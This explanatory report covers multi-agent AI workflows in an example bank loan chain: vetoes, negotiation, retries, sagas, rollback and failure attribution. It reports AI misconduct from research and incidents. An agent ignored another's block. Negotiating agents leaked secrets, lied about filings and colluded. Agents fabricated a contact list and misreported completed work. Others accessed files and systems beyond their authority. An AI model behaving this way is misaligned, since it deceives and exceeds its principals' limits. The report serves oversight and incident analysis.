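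There are practical reasons for the restriction too. An accuracy of 99% is an average over ordinary cases, and the agent may do much worse on sanctions matches, which often involve unusual spellings and incomplete records. The 99% may also come from a different task, such as checking whether an application is complete. If high confidence were enough to cancel a veto, an overconfident agent would cancel the most vetoes.

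The more accurate agent can still send its evidence, such as a different date of birth, to a compliance officer with the authority to lift the hold. The payment program should enforce the hold until the officer lifts it, because an agent may ignore another agent's veto. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a release agent shipped software despite another agent's "BLOCK". The veto should also be narrow, letting the screening agent stop the transfer but not change the applicant's credit score. If compliance officers lift nearly every hold, the bank should improve the screening instead of letting another agent ignore it.

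### Agents that bargain for different principals

The loan chain has no negotiating agent, so suppose the bank adds one to discuss terms with the applicant's agent. The applicant would value the right to skip one instalment a year at €300, and it would cost the bank €100 (invented figures). If the applicant pays €200 more in interest for this right, both sides gain €100. Agents that discuss only the interest rate might still agree on a valid contract, but they would miss this deal and the €200 of joint value it creates.

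In contract negotiations run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents for buyers and sellers reached 175 valid agreements and filed matching contracts. In 73 of them (42%), different terms could have made at least one side better off without harming the other. The researchers could calculate this because they had set both sides' private values. They compared the agreements with the best possible deals rather than with deals made by human negotiators, so the result does not show whether people would have done better.

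One seller's agent accepted the buyer's first offer of $17,400 because the offer exceeded the $16,000 minimum that the agent's files supported. The same files listed another term that would have increased its principal's gain, but the agent never raised it. Checking only whether the offer was within the agent's limits would have missed the problem.

Across 180 runs, negotiations with four agents scored lower than those with two, regardless of which of two models represented the buyer and which the seller. Reviews of the messages also found that some agents revealed the worst price their principal would accept or falsely claimed to have filed documents. The researchers call the comparison of team sizes descriptive, so it does not establish why the larger teams did worse.

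An agent can also reach a good settlement while behaving badly. In a dispute over a service outage, both agents recorded the same credit of $24,000, and the result passed all ten checks. But during the discussion, the vendor's agent revealed the cause of the outage, which its principal had told it to keep secret, and its conduct scored four out of ten. A bank that uses a negotiating agent therefore has to review the agent's messages as well as the contracts it signs.

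Clear procedures helped in a negotiation over cloud services. The buyer's agent listed the contract length, monthly commitment and discount exactly as it intended to file them, and asked the seller's agent to raise any differences first. Both agents confirmed the terms before filing, and the buyer's agent also checked the arithmetic independently. The bank could require the same exchange before anyone signs a loan contract, to prevent a new conflict over what the settlement meant.

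An agreed mechanism can reduce the need to trust the other side. In the same study's sealed-bid auctions, the highest authorised bid won. Deceptive bidders lost to honest ones that bid their maximum, without any agent having to detect the deception. Similarly, an applicant's agent could ask several banks for sealed offers in a fixed format and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

Mechanisms are vulnerable to collusion among participants. When prompts encouraged collusion in simulated markets, some models colluded as buyers in almost every market, while others consistently refused. No model colluded without such a prompt. Fixed formats also leave out terms that could benefit both sides, such as the right to skip an instalment. Mechanisms therefore suit simple offers that are easy to compare, while negotiation suits deals in which the two sides value different terms.

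### Acting on the resolution

Once the bank has established the right income, somebody still has to correct the file, run the score again and release any locks. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could complete this kind of work. It gave 15 models 600 computer tasks in which reports from other agents contradicted each other or the state of the system.

In one task, an outdated status page showed an expense claim of €850.00, but a photographed receipt showed the correct amount, €725.46. The wrong figure appeared 14 times in the available text and the correct one appeared only in the image, so an agent had to open the receipt rather than count mentions to find the answer.

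OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks in the main comparison, at 28.7%, but it could take up to 40 steps while the other models had 20. Its lead over second-placed Claude Opus 5, at 25.2%, was not statistically significant. In a separate test of step limits, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps and 30.7% with 60. More reasoning helped less, with Claude Opus 5 passing 23.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 25.2% at its highest.

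These pass rates understate how well the agents did individual parts of the work, because an agent passed a task only if it met every requirement. GPT-6 Astra met 66.8% of the requirements in an average task. For a loan, however, the stricter measure is often the relevant one, because correcting an income helps little if the payment agent still has the old score.

Lai and colleagues also compared tasks that required agents only to investigate a conflict with tasks that required them to resolve it by changing something. In 12 kinds of scenario, requiring action cut the pass rate from 28.1% to 11.0%. In eight other kinds, used as controls, the tasks at the same points in the sequence did not have this extra requirement, and their pass rates barely differed, at 20.4% and 19.3%. The difference between the two changes was −18.2 percentage points (95% interval −29.1 to −7.2).

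This evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. A separate exact test gave a *p*-value of .052, just above the usual threshold of .05. The difference in the average share of requirements met was smaller than the difference in pass rates, at −7.9 points, and could easily have been due to chance (*p* = .252). Requiring action may therefore have caused agents to miss one or two more requirements, enough to fail the task. Pass rates also fell as the required action became more complete, from 12.3% when agents had to advance a procedure to 4.4% when they had to finish it.

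Agents were particularly weak at closing actions. Depending on the model, they failed 58% to 72% of them, often because they did not release a shared lock or hand the task to another agent. They also failed 83% to 97% of the checks on whether they had acted within the right period. GPT-6 Astra rarely ran out of steps, but often stopped before completing its closing actions.

The agents were told that a contradiction existed, so the experiment does not test whether they would have noticed it unprompted. They also worked from recorded messages and could not question the other agents. In a real workflow, contradictions could be harder to detect, but questioning the other agents might resolve some that the recordings could not.

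The bank can leave less of this closing work to its agents by giving some of it to an ordinary program. When an arbiter changes the income to €2,400, the program could cancel the old score, request a new one and hold the payment until the new score arrives. The conflict should stay open until the program confirms that every agent uses the corrected figure and that no lock remains.

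## Stopping an error from spreading and undoing its effects

By the time the bank learns that an applicant earns €2,400 a month instead of €4,200, other agents may have used the wrong figure. The bank can respond in five ways, roughly in this order:

1. **Hold the affected output.** The orchestrator blocks the income field so that no other agent can use it.
2. **Stop dependent steps.** It pauses the score, the payment and the letter for this application, while other loans continue.
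3. **Retry the step or replace the agent.** The document-reading agent tries again, or another agent or an employee reads the payslip.
4. **Restore a checkpoint.** The orchestrator returns the application to an earlier saved state, from before the misreading.
5. **Compensate for completed actions.** If the payment agent has already paid out the loan, the bank has to arrange the money's return.

The bank can pause work before it knows the cause of the error. It has to do this before it repairs anything, because an agent still working from the wrong income could undo the repair.

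### Stopping sub-agents

Some agents start sub-agents to do part of their work. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after the agent that started them has stopped. Suppose the bank's orchestrator were an agent that had started three sub-agents to search an applicant's account statements. If the bank stopped only the orchestrator, a sub-agent could write the old income back into the file after the correction.

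Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass any stop signal on to its sub-agents. But an orchestrator that crashes may never send the signal, so they also suggest time limits. For example, each sub-agent's access could expire after ten minutes unless the orchestrator renews it. A shorter limit would stop abandoned sub-agents sooner, but late renewals would interrupt valid work more often. Caps on the number of sub-agents and their tool calls limit the damage they can do before their access expires.

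The bank can't shut down sub-agents that belong to the vendor. It can only cut off their access to its own systems and refuse their results.

### When retries help

Suppose 10% of first attempts at a step fail, and half of these failures come from bad input, such as an unreadable scan. The other half have temporary causes, such as an overloaded server. If each retry clears nine in ten of the remaining temporary failures, then after *k* retries

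failure rate = 5% + 5% × 0.1^*k*

One retry lowers the failure rate from 10% to 5.5%, and a second lowers it to 5.05%. More retries can't bring it below 5%, because retrying doesn't make an unreadable scan readable. To go lower, the bank needs a new scan or an agent that reads poor scans better.

Retries carry an extra risk with language models, which can give a different answer each time. If the orchestrator repeats a step until the result passes a range check, it may accept an income that is plausible but wrong. Microsoft's *Operate reliably at scale*, a training unit for software developers, recommends limiting retries and escalating to a person after the same check fails twice.

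Retries can also make an overload worse. If 1,000 requests fail and the orchestrator repeats each one three times, the overloaded agent receives 4,000 requests in total. A circuit breaker prevents this by cutting off calls to a failing agent. It might open after five failures in a row and reject every call for the next minute. It then lets one test call through and restores normal traffic if that call succeeds. Otherwise, it rejects calls for another minute before testing again.

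During Monday's outage, a circuit breaker would have stopped the orchestrator from sending applications to a screening agent that could not answer, but the loans would still have had to wait for screening. A breaker reacts only to failures it can detect. The agent with the outdated sanctions list answered promptly, so its breaker would have stayed closed and let applications through unless the bank also counted failed test applications as failures.

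### Repeating a payment request safely

Repeating a payment is riskier than rereading a payslip because the money may be sent twice. If the payment agent receives no reply, its request may have been lost, the payment may have gone through without an acknowledgement, or the request may still be in progress. An idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to every attempt at the same payment, makes a retry safe in all three cases. The payment system makes only one payment for each key and answers any repeated request with the original result.

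In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. When an action had succeeded but the acknowledgement was lost, six frontier models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had succeeded before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they found nothing when they checked, and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, since the agents saw no error.

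Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. The agent can't tell a payment request that never arrived from one that is merely slow. It has to send another request in the first case to finish the task, so it also sends one in the second, and the customer gets paid twice. Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. With delays of up to two hours, waiting one hour gave the right result in only 84%.

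Offering identifiers for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the identifier on the first attempt or changed it on a retry. The orchestrator should therefore assign one identifier to each intended payment rather than let a model invent it. This also matters after a restart, because a model restored from a checkpoint may word its request differently, as *ACRFence* (2026) points out. *ACRFence* also reports that none of 12 agent frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

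Agents in Li's study reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, so the bank has to look for duplicates in its ledger. Because Li introduced the faults deliberately, the results show how agents handle them but not how often duplicates occur in normal operation.

### The saga method

Restoring a checkpoint can reset the bank's own file but cannot bring back money. Databases had a related problem with long jobs, which they normally treat as all or nothing by locking every record a job uses until it ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into short steps that each finish and release their records. Every step *T* has a compensating step *C*. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

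complete: *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

stopped after step *j*: *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each one cancels the effect of a step but does not necessarily restore the earlier state. Suppose a bank's lending budget for the day is €100,000. One loan reserves €15,000 and another €20,000, which leaves €65,000. If the bank then cancels the first loan, it has to add €15,000 to the current figure, making it €80,000. Restoring the original €100,000 would erase the second loan's reservation.

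A saga can also recover by moving forward. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe save-points, from which the system can resume after compensating only for the steps taken since. If a loan passes every check and the payment system then breaks down, it makes more sense to wait and retry the payment than to cancel the loan.

Because each step in this method releases its records early, other work may use a result that the bank later cancels. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

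### Compensation in the loan chain

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Document reading | Withdraw the fields and every result that used them | Copies in other agents' memory |
| Credit scoring | Withdraw the score and calculate a new one | Decisions already based on the score |
| Screening | The vendor withdraws the clearance | The vendor has seen the applicant's data |
| Payment | Ask the recipient's bank to return the money, or agree on repayment | The recipient may have spent it |
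| Customer letter | Send a correction | The applicant may have acted on the first letter |

The payment should come after every check because, of the steps whose timing the bank can choose, it is the hardest to reverse. Suppose screening stops 20 of every 1,000 applicants (an invented figure). If the bank paid first, it would have to recover 20 loans worth €300,000 in total. At the 60% recovery rate assumed earlier, it would lose about €120,000, and it might also have broken the law. If it screened first, the orchestrator would only have to cancel 20 applications.

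The bank should send the approval letter after the payment goes through, because it can resend the letter if it fails to go out. If the bank sent the letter first and the payment then failed, the applicant might already have spent money counting on the payment.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* suggests sorting actions in advance by whether an organisation can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. In the loan chain, this group would include letters and any transfer of personal data to an outside firm.

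Papers disagree on whether compensation needs separate permission. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, permission for an action includes permission to reverse it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. Automatic permission is fine for releasing a budget reservation, but taking back €15,000 should require a separate decision, because a false alarm could harm a customer who did nothing wrong.

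Sometimes every way of handling an error causes a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that before a system abandons a workflow with an irreversible step, it should explain the tradeoff and let the user choose which loss to accept. If an applicant has already bought a car with a loan approved using the wrong income figure, the bank could offer smaller instalments or early repayment instead of automatically demanding the money back.

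### Sagas for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to teams of language-model agents. The system records each action, its compensation and the other actions that depend on it. If a flight booking fails, for example, the system cancels the hotel and train bookings that depended on it. Separate agents, each given only a small amount of information, check the work.

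The March 2025 tests of SagaLLM used planning puzzles rather than real bookings or payments. In one, a three-hour flight delay disrupted a family's plan to get home in time for Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended and served dinner late, although its instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM addressed this by storing the constraints outside the conversation and returning everyone to the last saved state before making a new plan. The example supports keeping constraints in a separate record but provides little evidence about reversing real transactions.

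Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved recovery out of the model's planning. Their program logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it if the cause seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the logged actions in reverse order. It then tells the agent what happened. The researchers compared it with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents on three tasks whose failures the instructions did not mention, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

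| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights, cancelling two when the third fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

SagaLLM plans ahead, so an unexpected failure can force it to replan. In an extra test with no compute limit, it replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before failing. A stronger model did not reliably help. With GPT-5.4, all four systems failed the flight task in all three runs.

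Three runs per task are too few for firm conclusions. Most of the researchers work for WSO2, a software company, and they had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a log helps with unexpected failures than of how much better RAC is.

RAC also assumes that a tool has had no lasting effect when it finds no compensating action for that tool. This would be dangerous in a bank, because RAC could report a clean recovery after an incorrect letter had gone out. When searching for alternatives, it could also replace the approved screening service with one that does not meet the bank's legal duties. The bank should write its own list of compensations and permitted substitutes, and mark every action that has none.

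Writing the list in advance also lets staff review it before anything fails. *POLAR* (2026) criticises SagaLLM and STRATUS (whose undo agent reverses a stack of recorded actions) because people can audit their rollbacks only afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Corrections that must stay visible

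An ordinary rollback removes failed work as if it had never happened. For regulated steps, this could hide the error from auditors and destroy records the bank has to keep. Restoring yesterday's copy of the whole database would also delete today's valid identity checks and payments for other customers.

The bank should correct a record by adding to it. If the payment agent sends €15,000 by mistake and the money comes back, the ledger should show both transfers, even though they add up to zero. The wrong income figure should also stay on file, marked as withdrawn, until its retention period ends. A new entry should give the correct figure of €2,400, the account statement that supports it, the time of the correction and who approved it.

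Auditors need both entries, but agents should normally receive only the current one. Otherwise, an agent that searches the file might find €4,200 and use it again.

*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If the payment and the letter are both linked to the income entry and that entry proves wrong, the bank can quickly find everything it may have to compensate for.

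### A contact list that never existed

An error that enters shared files or memory can survive repeated correction. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together on open-ended goals. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco. They ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

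In AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, the o3 agent invented a list of 93 contacts and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story the event was to celebrate, instead of reporting that the list was missing. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. All four searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

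Every agent spent more than eight hours on the search. Reid and colleagues write that a person ended it, but according to AI Village's account, the agents gave up. The event still took place, and 23 people attended.

The empty file let the false belief spread without any further message from o3. Correcting o3 later would still have left the file in place for the next agent to find. Its name also suggested that somebody had exported a real list, so an agent that found it empty could conclude that the contacts were lost and keep looking for them.

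Memory made the belief last even longer. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that Village agents regularly choose what to save, condense their notes when they grow too long, and begin each session with those notes. A summary can keep "we have 93 contacts" but lose the fact that o3 was the only source. Each agent also has its own memory, so a correction has to reach all four. The agents made a similar mistake when they believed they had lost sign-up responses. In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser tells them that one agent had probably made up the loss and all of them had then saved it to memory.

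Provenance labels, which record where information came from, could have helped. With a label such as "created by Sonnet at o3's request; no source; empty", the other agents could have distinguished the file from a list somebody had found. Reid and colleagues recommend such labels and suggest telling agents to give more weight to verified files.

Labels would not have stopped o3 from inventing the list, and the agents might have ignored them as they ignored people. Labels are also unreliable if agents write their own, so the file system should record the author and time automatically. Even an accurate label shows only where information came from, not whether it is correct. The label on the misread income of €4,200 would correctly name a real payslip and the agent that read it.

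Using models from three companies for the four agents did not prevent the problem either. Newer models may be less prone to it. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organisers eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, and that GPT-5.2 had not invented resources in the same way. She cautions that the Village can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

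For a loan, the bank should correct the shared file before it corrects each agent's memory, because an agent may relearn the wrong income if it is still in the file. The bank can restore an agent's memory from a checkpoint saved before the error.

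## Tracing causes and settling responsibility across organisations

After correcting its records, the bank still has to find out what went wrong and who will pay for it. Suppose the screening agent cleared an applicant against the outdated sanctions list, the bank paid the applicant, and the applicant turns out to be on the new list. The vendor caused the error, but the authorities will hold the bank responsible because it made the payment. Whether the bank can recover its losses from the vendor depends largely on their contract.

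Reid and colleagues call the search for the agent that caused an outcome causal attribution, and the search for the principal behind that agent principal attribution. An investigator can identify the agent but not the principal. The agent may have acted through an account that several principals share, or served several principals without recording which one each task was for. The organisation's identity system may also not link the agent to a named owner.

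Reid and colleagues say existing identity standards can close these gaps, and they recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. If the vendor runs 40 copies of its screening agent under a shared identifier and only one used the outdated list, the results of all 40 would be in doubt.

### Three obstacles to finding the cause

The simplest obstacle is an incomplete record. Each agent holds only its own part of the history, and its log may leave out a fact that matters, such as the date of the sanctions list.

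Even with a complete record, the decisive step can be hard to identify. The misread income looks ordinary in the log, as do the score and payment that follow from it. The first sign of trouble may be a missed instalment months later.

Sometimes no single step is decisive because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable, as with the cautious scoring agents described earlier. Better records help with the other two obstacles, but Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can only be attributed to all the participating agents together. They suggest assigning accountability in advance, for example to the owner of a system or whoever approved it. The bank could make its head of consumer lending accountable for unequal approval rates, whichever agents produce them.

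### Replaying a run with one step changed

Researchers usually define the cause of a failure by asking what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a step a decisive error if correcting it, and running the workflow onwards from there, would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest:

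cause = the earliest step *t* such that correcting *t* makes the run succeed

To test whether the misread income was decisive, an investigator would restore the loan file to its state just before the document-reading agent acted, replace €4,200 with the correct €2,400 and let the other agents continue. If the bank now refuses the loan or offers a smaller one that the applicant can repay, the misreading was decisive.

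Attributing a failure to the earliest step is a convention, and others are also reasonable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and missed it, the paper attributes the failure to that agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a method based on the Shapley value, which divides an outcome among its contributors by averaging what each adds.

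If the scoring agent was meant to compare the income with the account statement but did not, correcting either agent's step would have prevented the loss.

| Rule | Document-reading agent's share | Scoring agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | 100% | 0% |
| Missed duty to catch the error | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% |

The Shapley shares come from starting with a faultless run and adding the two errors one at a time. The first error does no harm, because the other agent still does its job, and the second causes the whole loss. Each agent's error comes second in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over both gives each agent half the loss.

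If the bank owns both agents, the choice of rule affects only which one it repairs first. If a vendor supplied the document reader, that choice could determine who pays. The parties should therefore agree on a rule before they know which of them it would favour.

Because a rerun can turn out differently by chance, *Causal Agent Replay* lets the agent take the step again and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. A similar calculation works for a corrected step:

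effect of an error = failure rate with the original step − failure rate with the corrected step

If 18 of 20 replays fail with the original reading and 3 of 20 with the corrected one (invented figures), the original reading raises the failure rate by 90% − 15% = 75 percentage points. The 15% of replays that still fail with the corrected reading must have other causes. *Causal Agent Replay* has been checked only against artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real workflows is uncertain.

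Many methods skip the replay and have a model judge from the log what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that one cannot tell from a finished log whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They had two automated reviewers check 41 papers on agent failures. One reviewer found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

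Replaying a run from a saved state can also be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test system whose tools failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail, and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing only the copies would have led to the wrong conclusion that the replay was faithful.

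This experiment used a fixed program in place of the agent, and the final result was the same in every condition, so the study does not show that the differences would change who is blamed. It does show why a tester should first replay a run unchanged and compare it with the original. Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model, in which case the tester needs many reruns with and without the change being tested.

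To measure the full effect of the misreading, the tester has to correct the income in both the agents' messages and the shared file, or start the replay before the error. The replay also needs a simulated payment system, so it doesn't send the applicant another €15,000.

### How accurate automated attribution is

Zhang and colleagues built the first well-known benchmark for this task, Who&When, from failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and language models then tried to identify both. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step, and different methods produced the two results. Reading the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for the step.

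Newer methods do better, but their results vary widely between tests. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read each log and recorded the model's internal activity at every step. It then trained a smaller network on this activity to rank the steps by how likely each was to be the cause. The table compares how often three approaches ranked the annotated step first.

| Test | ReCast's training data | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | ReCast |
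|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by an algorithm | A separate collection | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, teams designed by hand | A separate collection | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent system | A separate collection | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One system | A separate collection | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | Other runs from the same benchmark | 11% | 54% | 84% |
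| Who&When Pro | Other runs from the same benchmark | 26% | 64% | 91% |

The 91% is a poor guide to what a bank could expect. *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the cause is known and everything before it worked. Random guessing finds the cause in a quarter of these runs, which suggests that many offer only a few steps to choose from. ReCast was also trained on failures made the same way. On the original Who&When and on TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally and ReCast's training runs came from other sources, it was wrong more often than right.

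ReCast was the most accurate method that Jin and colleagues compared, but they left out some competitors. Chen and colleagues, who created TraceElephant, tested an agent that proposed likely causes and then checked them by rerunning the system. It found 33.0% of the steps in the Magentic-One runs when it knew the correct answer to the original task, and 27.5% when it did not. ReCast found 27.0%, which is not a clear improvement on either result, though the test conditions differed slightly.

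Checking by replay has brought only a small gain so far. Across the three systems in TraceElephant, it raised average accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 failed runs. Average accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

People do not always agree on the answer either. Before discussing the cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 for agreement on the step, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of a method's apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible readings of the same log.

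For now, automated attribution is more useful for narrowing the search for a fault than for deciding who should pay for it. In the Captain-Agent runs, the annotated step was among ReCast's top five suggestions 78% of the time. Inspecting five steps instead of a hundred saves an employee a lot of work. But the vendor would have good reason to object if the bank billed it based on the first suggestion.

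A lack of training data may become less of an obstacle. *AgenTracer* uses replay and inserted faults to label failed runs automatically, which removes much of the manual annotation. A bank could do the same with copies of its own workflow, but inserted faults may be easier to find than the failures that customers and suppliers cause.

### Records that stop at an organisation's boundary

The bank usually sees only the vendor's answer, not the log behind it. Chen and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much this matters. When they removed the inputs each agent had received, accuracy in finding the responsible step fell from 30% to 19%. Removing the agents' configuration and the system's design as well lowered it to 17%. Accuracy in finding the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the original Who&When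 cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from logs that contained only outputs.

Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain. Each organisation may have a complete log, but nobody can join the logs. The screening agent's record might identify the applicant by the vendor's number, while the bank's record uses the loan number. The order of events can also be uncertain if the two systems' clocks differ by a minute.

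Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and signed segments, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. For one screening request, the process could work like this:

1. The bank assigns a case number, sends the applicant's file and signs a record of the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
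2. The vendor signs a record with the same case number and fingerprint, the agent's identifier and version, the date of the sanctions list and the result.
3. The bank signs a record of the result it received.

If the fingerprints match, both organisations worked from the same file. If the vendor signed "possible match" and the bank signed "no match", the error arose between the two systems. An investigator can establish both facts without seeing the vendor's internal instructions or copying the applicant's documents into a shared log.

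A signature shows that an organisation stands by a record, but not that the record is true. If the vendor's software mislabelled Tuesday's list as Friday's, the vendor could honestly sign a record saying it had used the current list when it had not. It could also leave out an embarrassing step before signing. The bank can use its records to detect a missing or altered handoff, but not to see what happened inside the vendor's system. To check important facts, it needs independent evidence, such as the date the EU published the list.

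Signed records still make disputes easier to settle, because neither side can later change its account without being caught. Both organisations could also send cryptographic hashes of their logs to an independent service every hour, so that neither could write a convenient record weeks later and pass it off as the original.

Replaying a failure across organisations requires more cooperation, because the bank cannot rerun the vendor's agent as it was on Thursday unless the vendor has kept that version of the agent and that copy of the list. The contract should require the vendor to preserve both once either side reports a failure, and to run its part of the replay if the bank asks.

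### Delays in two incidents in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long tracing and notification can take when no agreement links the organisations. In the first, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

In the second, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

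| Time elapsed | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to the first known discovery or disclosure | 3 days after the attack ended | 44 to 74 days |
| From then until the other step followed | 4 days until OpenAI traced its agents | 10 to 40 days until OpenAI told the government |
| Total | 7 days | 84 days |

The Medicare figures are ranges because it is uncertain when in August OpenAI found out. The Hugging Face total ends when the agents' owner identified them, whereas the Medicare total ends when the owner informed the government. The Medicare dates do not show whether the government had noticed anything itself.

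The delays call for different remedies. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. An identifier that outsiders could trace to an agent's owner might have shortened that search, if the agents had used it. In the Medicare case, most of the delay probably came before OpenAI knew of the problem, so better monitoring of its own agents would have helped more than faster reporting. But a duty to notify within 24 hours would still have saved 9 to 39 days.

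The two cases show that the organisation harmed by a failure and the one able to explain it may learn of it at quite different times, but two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. In the loan chain, the bank and the vendor can at least agree in advance on what each will tell the other.

### What to agree on beforehand

An agreement should first settle who reports what. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment make incident reporting mandatory, because a failure may be noticed by only one of them. If the vendor screens applicants for ten banks and one bank discovers that the list is outdated, the other nine need to know.

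The parties also need a joint response plan, with named contacts and a deadline that leaves the bank time to meet its legal deadlines. It helps to state that an early report is not an admission of liability. Otherwise, a vendor may fear that its first message will be used as evidence against it, which gives it a reason to investigate for another week before sending one.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

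Suppose the price is $16,000. A fresh check of the limit would have stopped the purchase, so the missing check is a decisive error. The buyer's original typing mistake also contributed. Both errors were on the buyer's side, and the seller could not have known about either. It seems fair for the buyer rather than the seller to bear the loss, although the buyer may have a claim against whoever supplied its agent.

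Several terms could have prevented the dispute or made it cheaper:

| Term | What it could require in this purchase (invented details) |
|---|---|
| Proof of authority | The buyer's agent shows a confirmation of its limit that is no more than five minutes old |
| Statement of terms | Both agents record the price, quantity and delivery date before committing, and the buyer receives a copy |
| Cooling-off period | The seller waits 24 hours before shipping, and the buyer can cancel during that time |
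| Cost of cancelling | The buyer pays $200 |
| Dispute procedure | A named arbitrator decides within ten days on the basis of both companies' signed logs |
| Liability | The buyer answers for its agent's commitments, and the seller for false statements by its own |

Recent proof of authority is the most direct remedy because it catches the error before the seller relies on the deal. Reid and colleagues also recommend that a person approve high-value purchases, though this takes away some of the speed that made an agent attractive.

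Whether a cooling-off period is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a loss. If one purchase in 200 is unauthorised, each costs the buyer $6,000, and the buyer catches 80% of them within a day, then

average saving = 0.005 × 0.8 × $6,000 = $24 per purchase

The period is worthwhile if a day's delay costs less than $24, but not if the hardware is urgent and each day of waiting costs $100. Sellers should also charge a cancellation fee, because otherwise a buyer's agent could reserve the same hardware from five sellers and cancel four of the orders the next morning.

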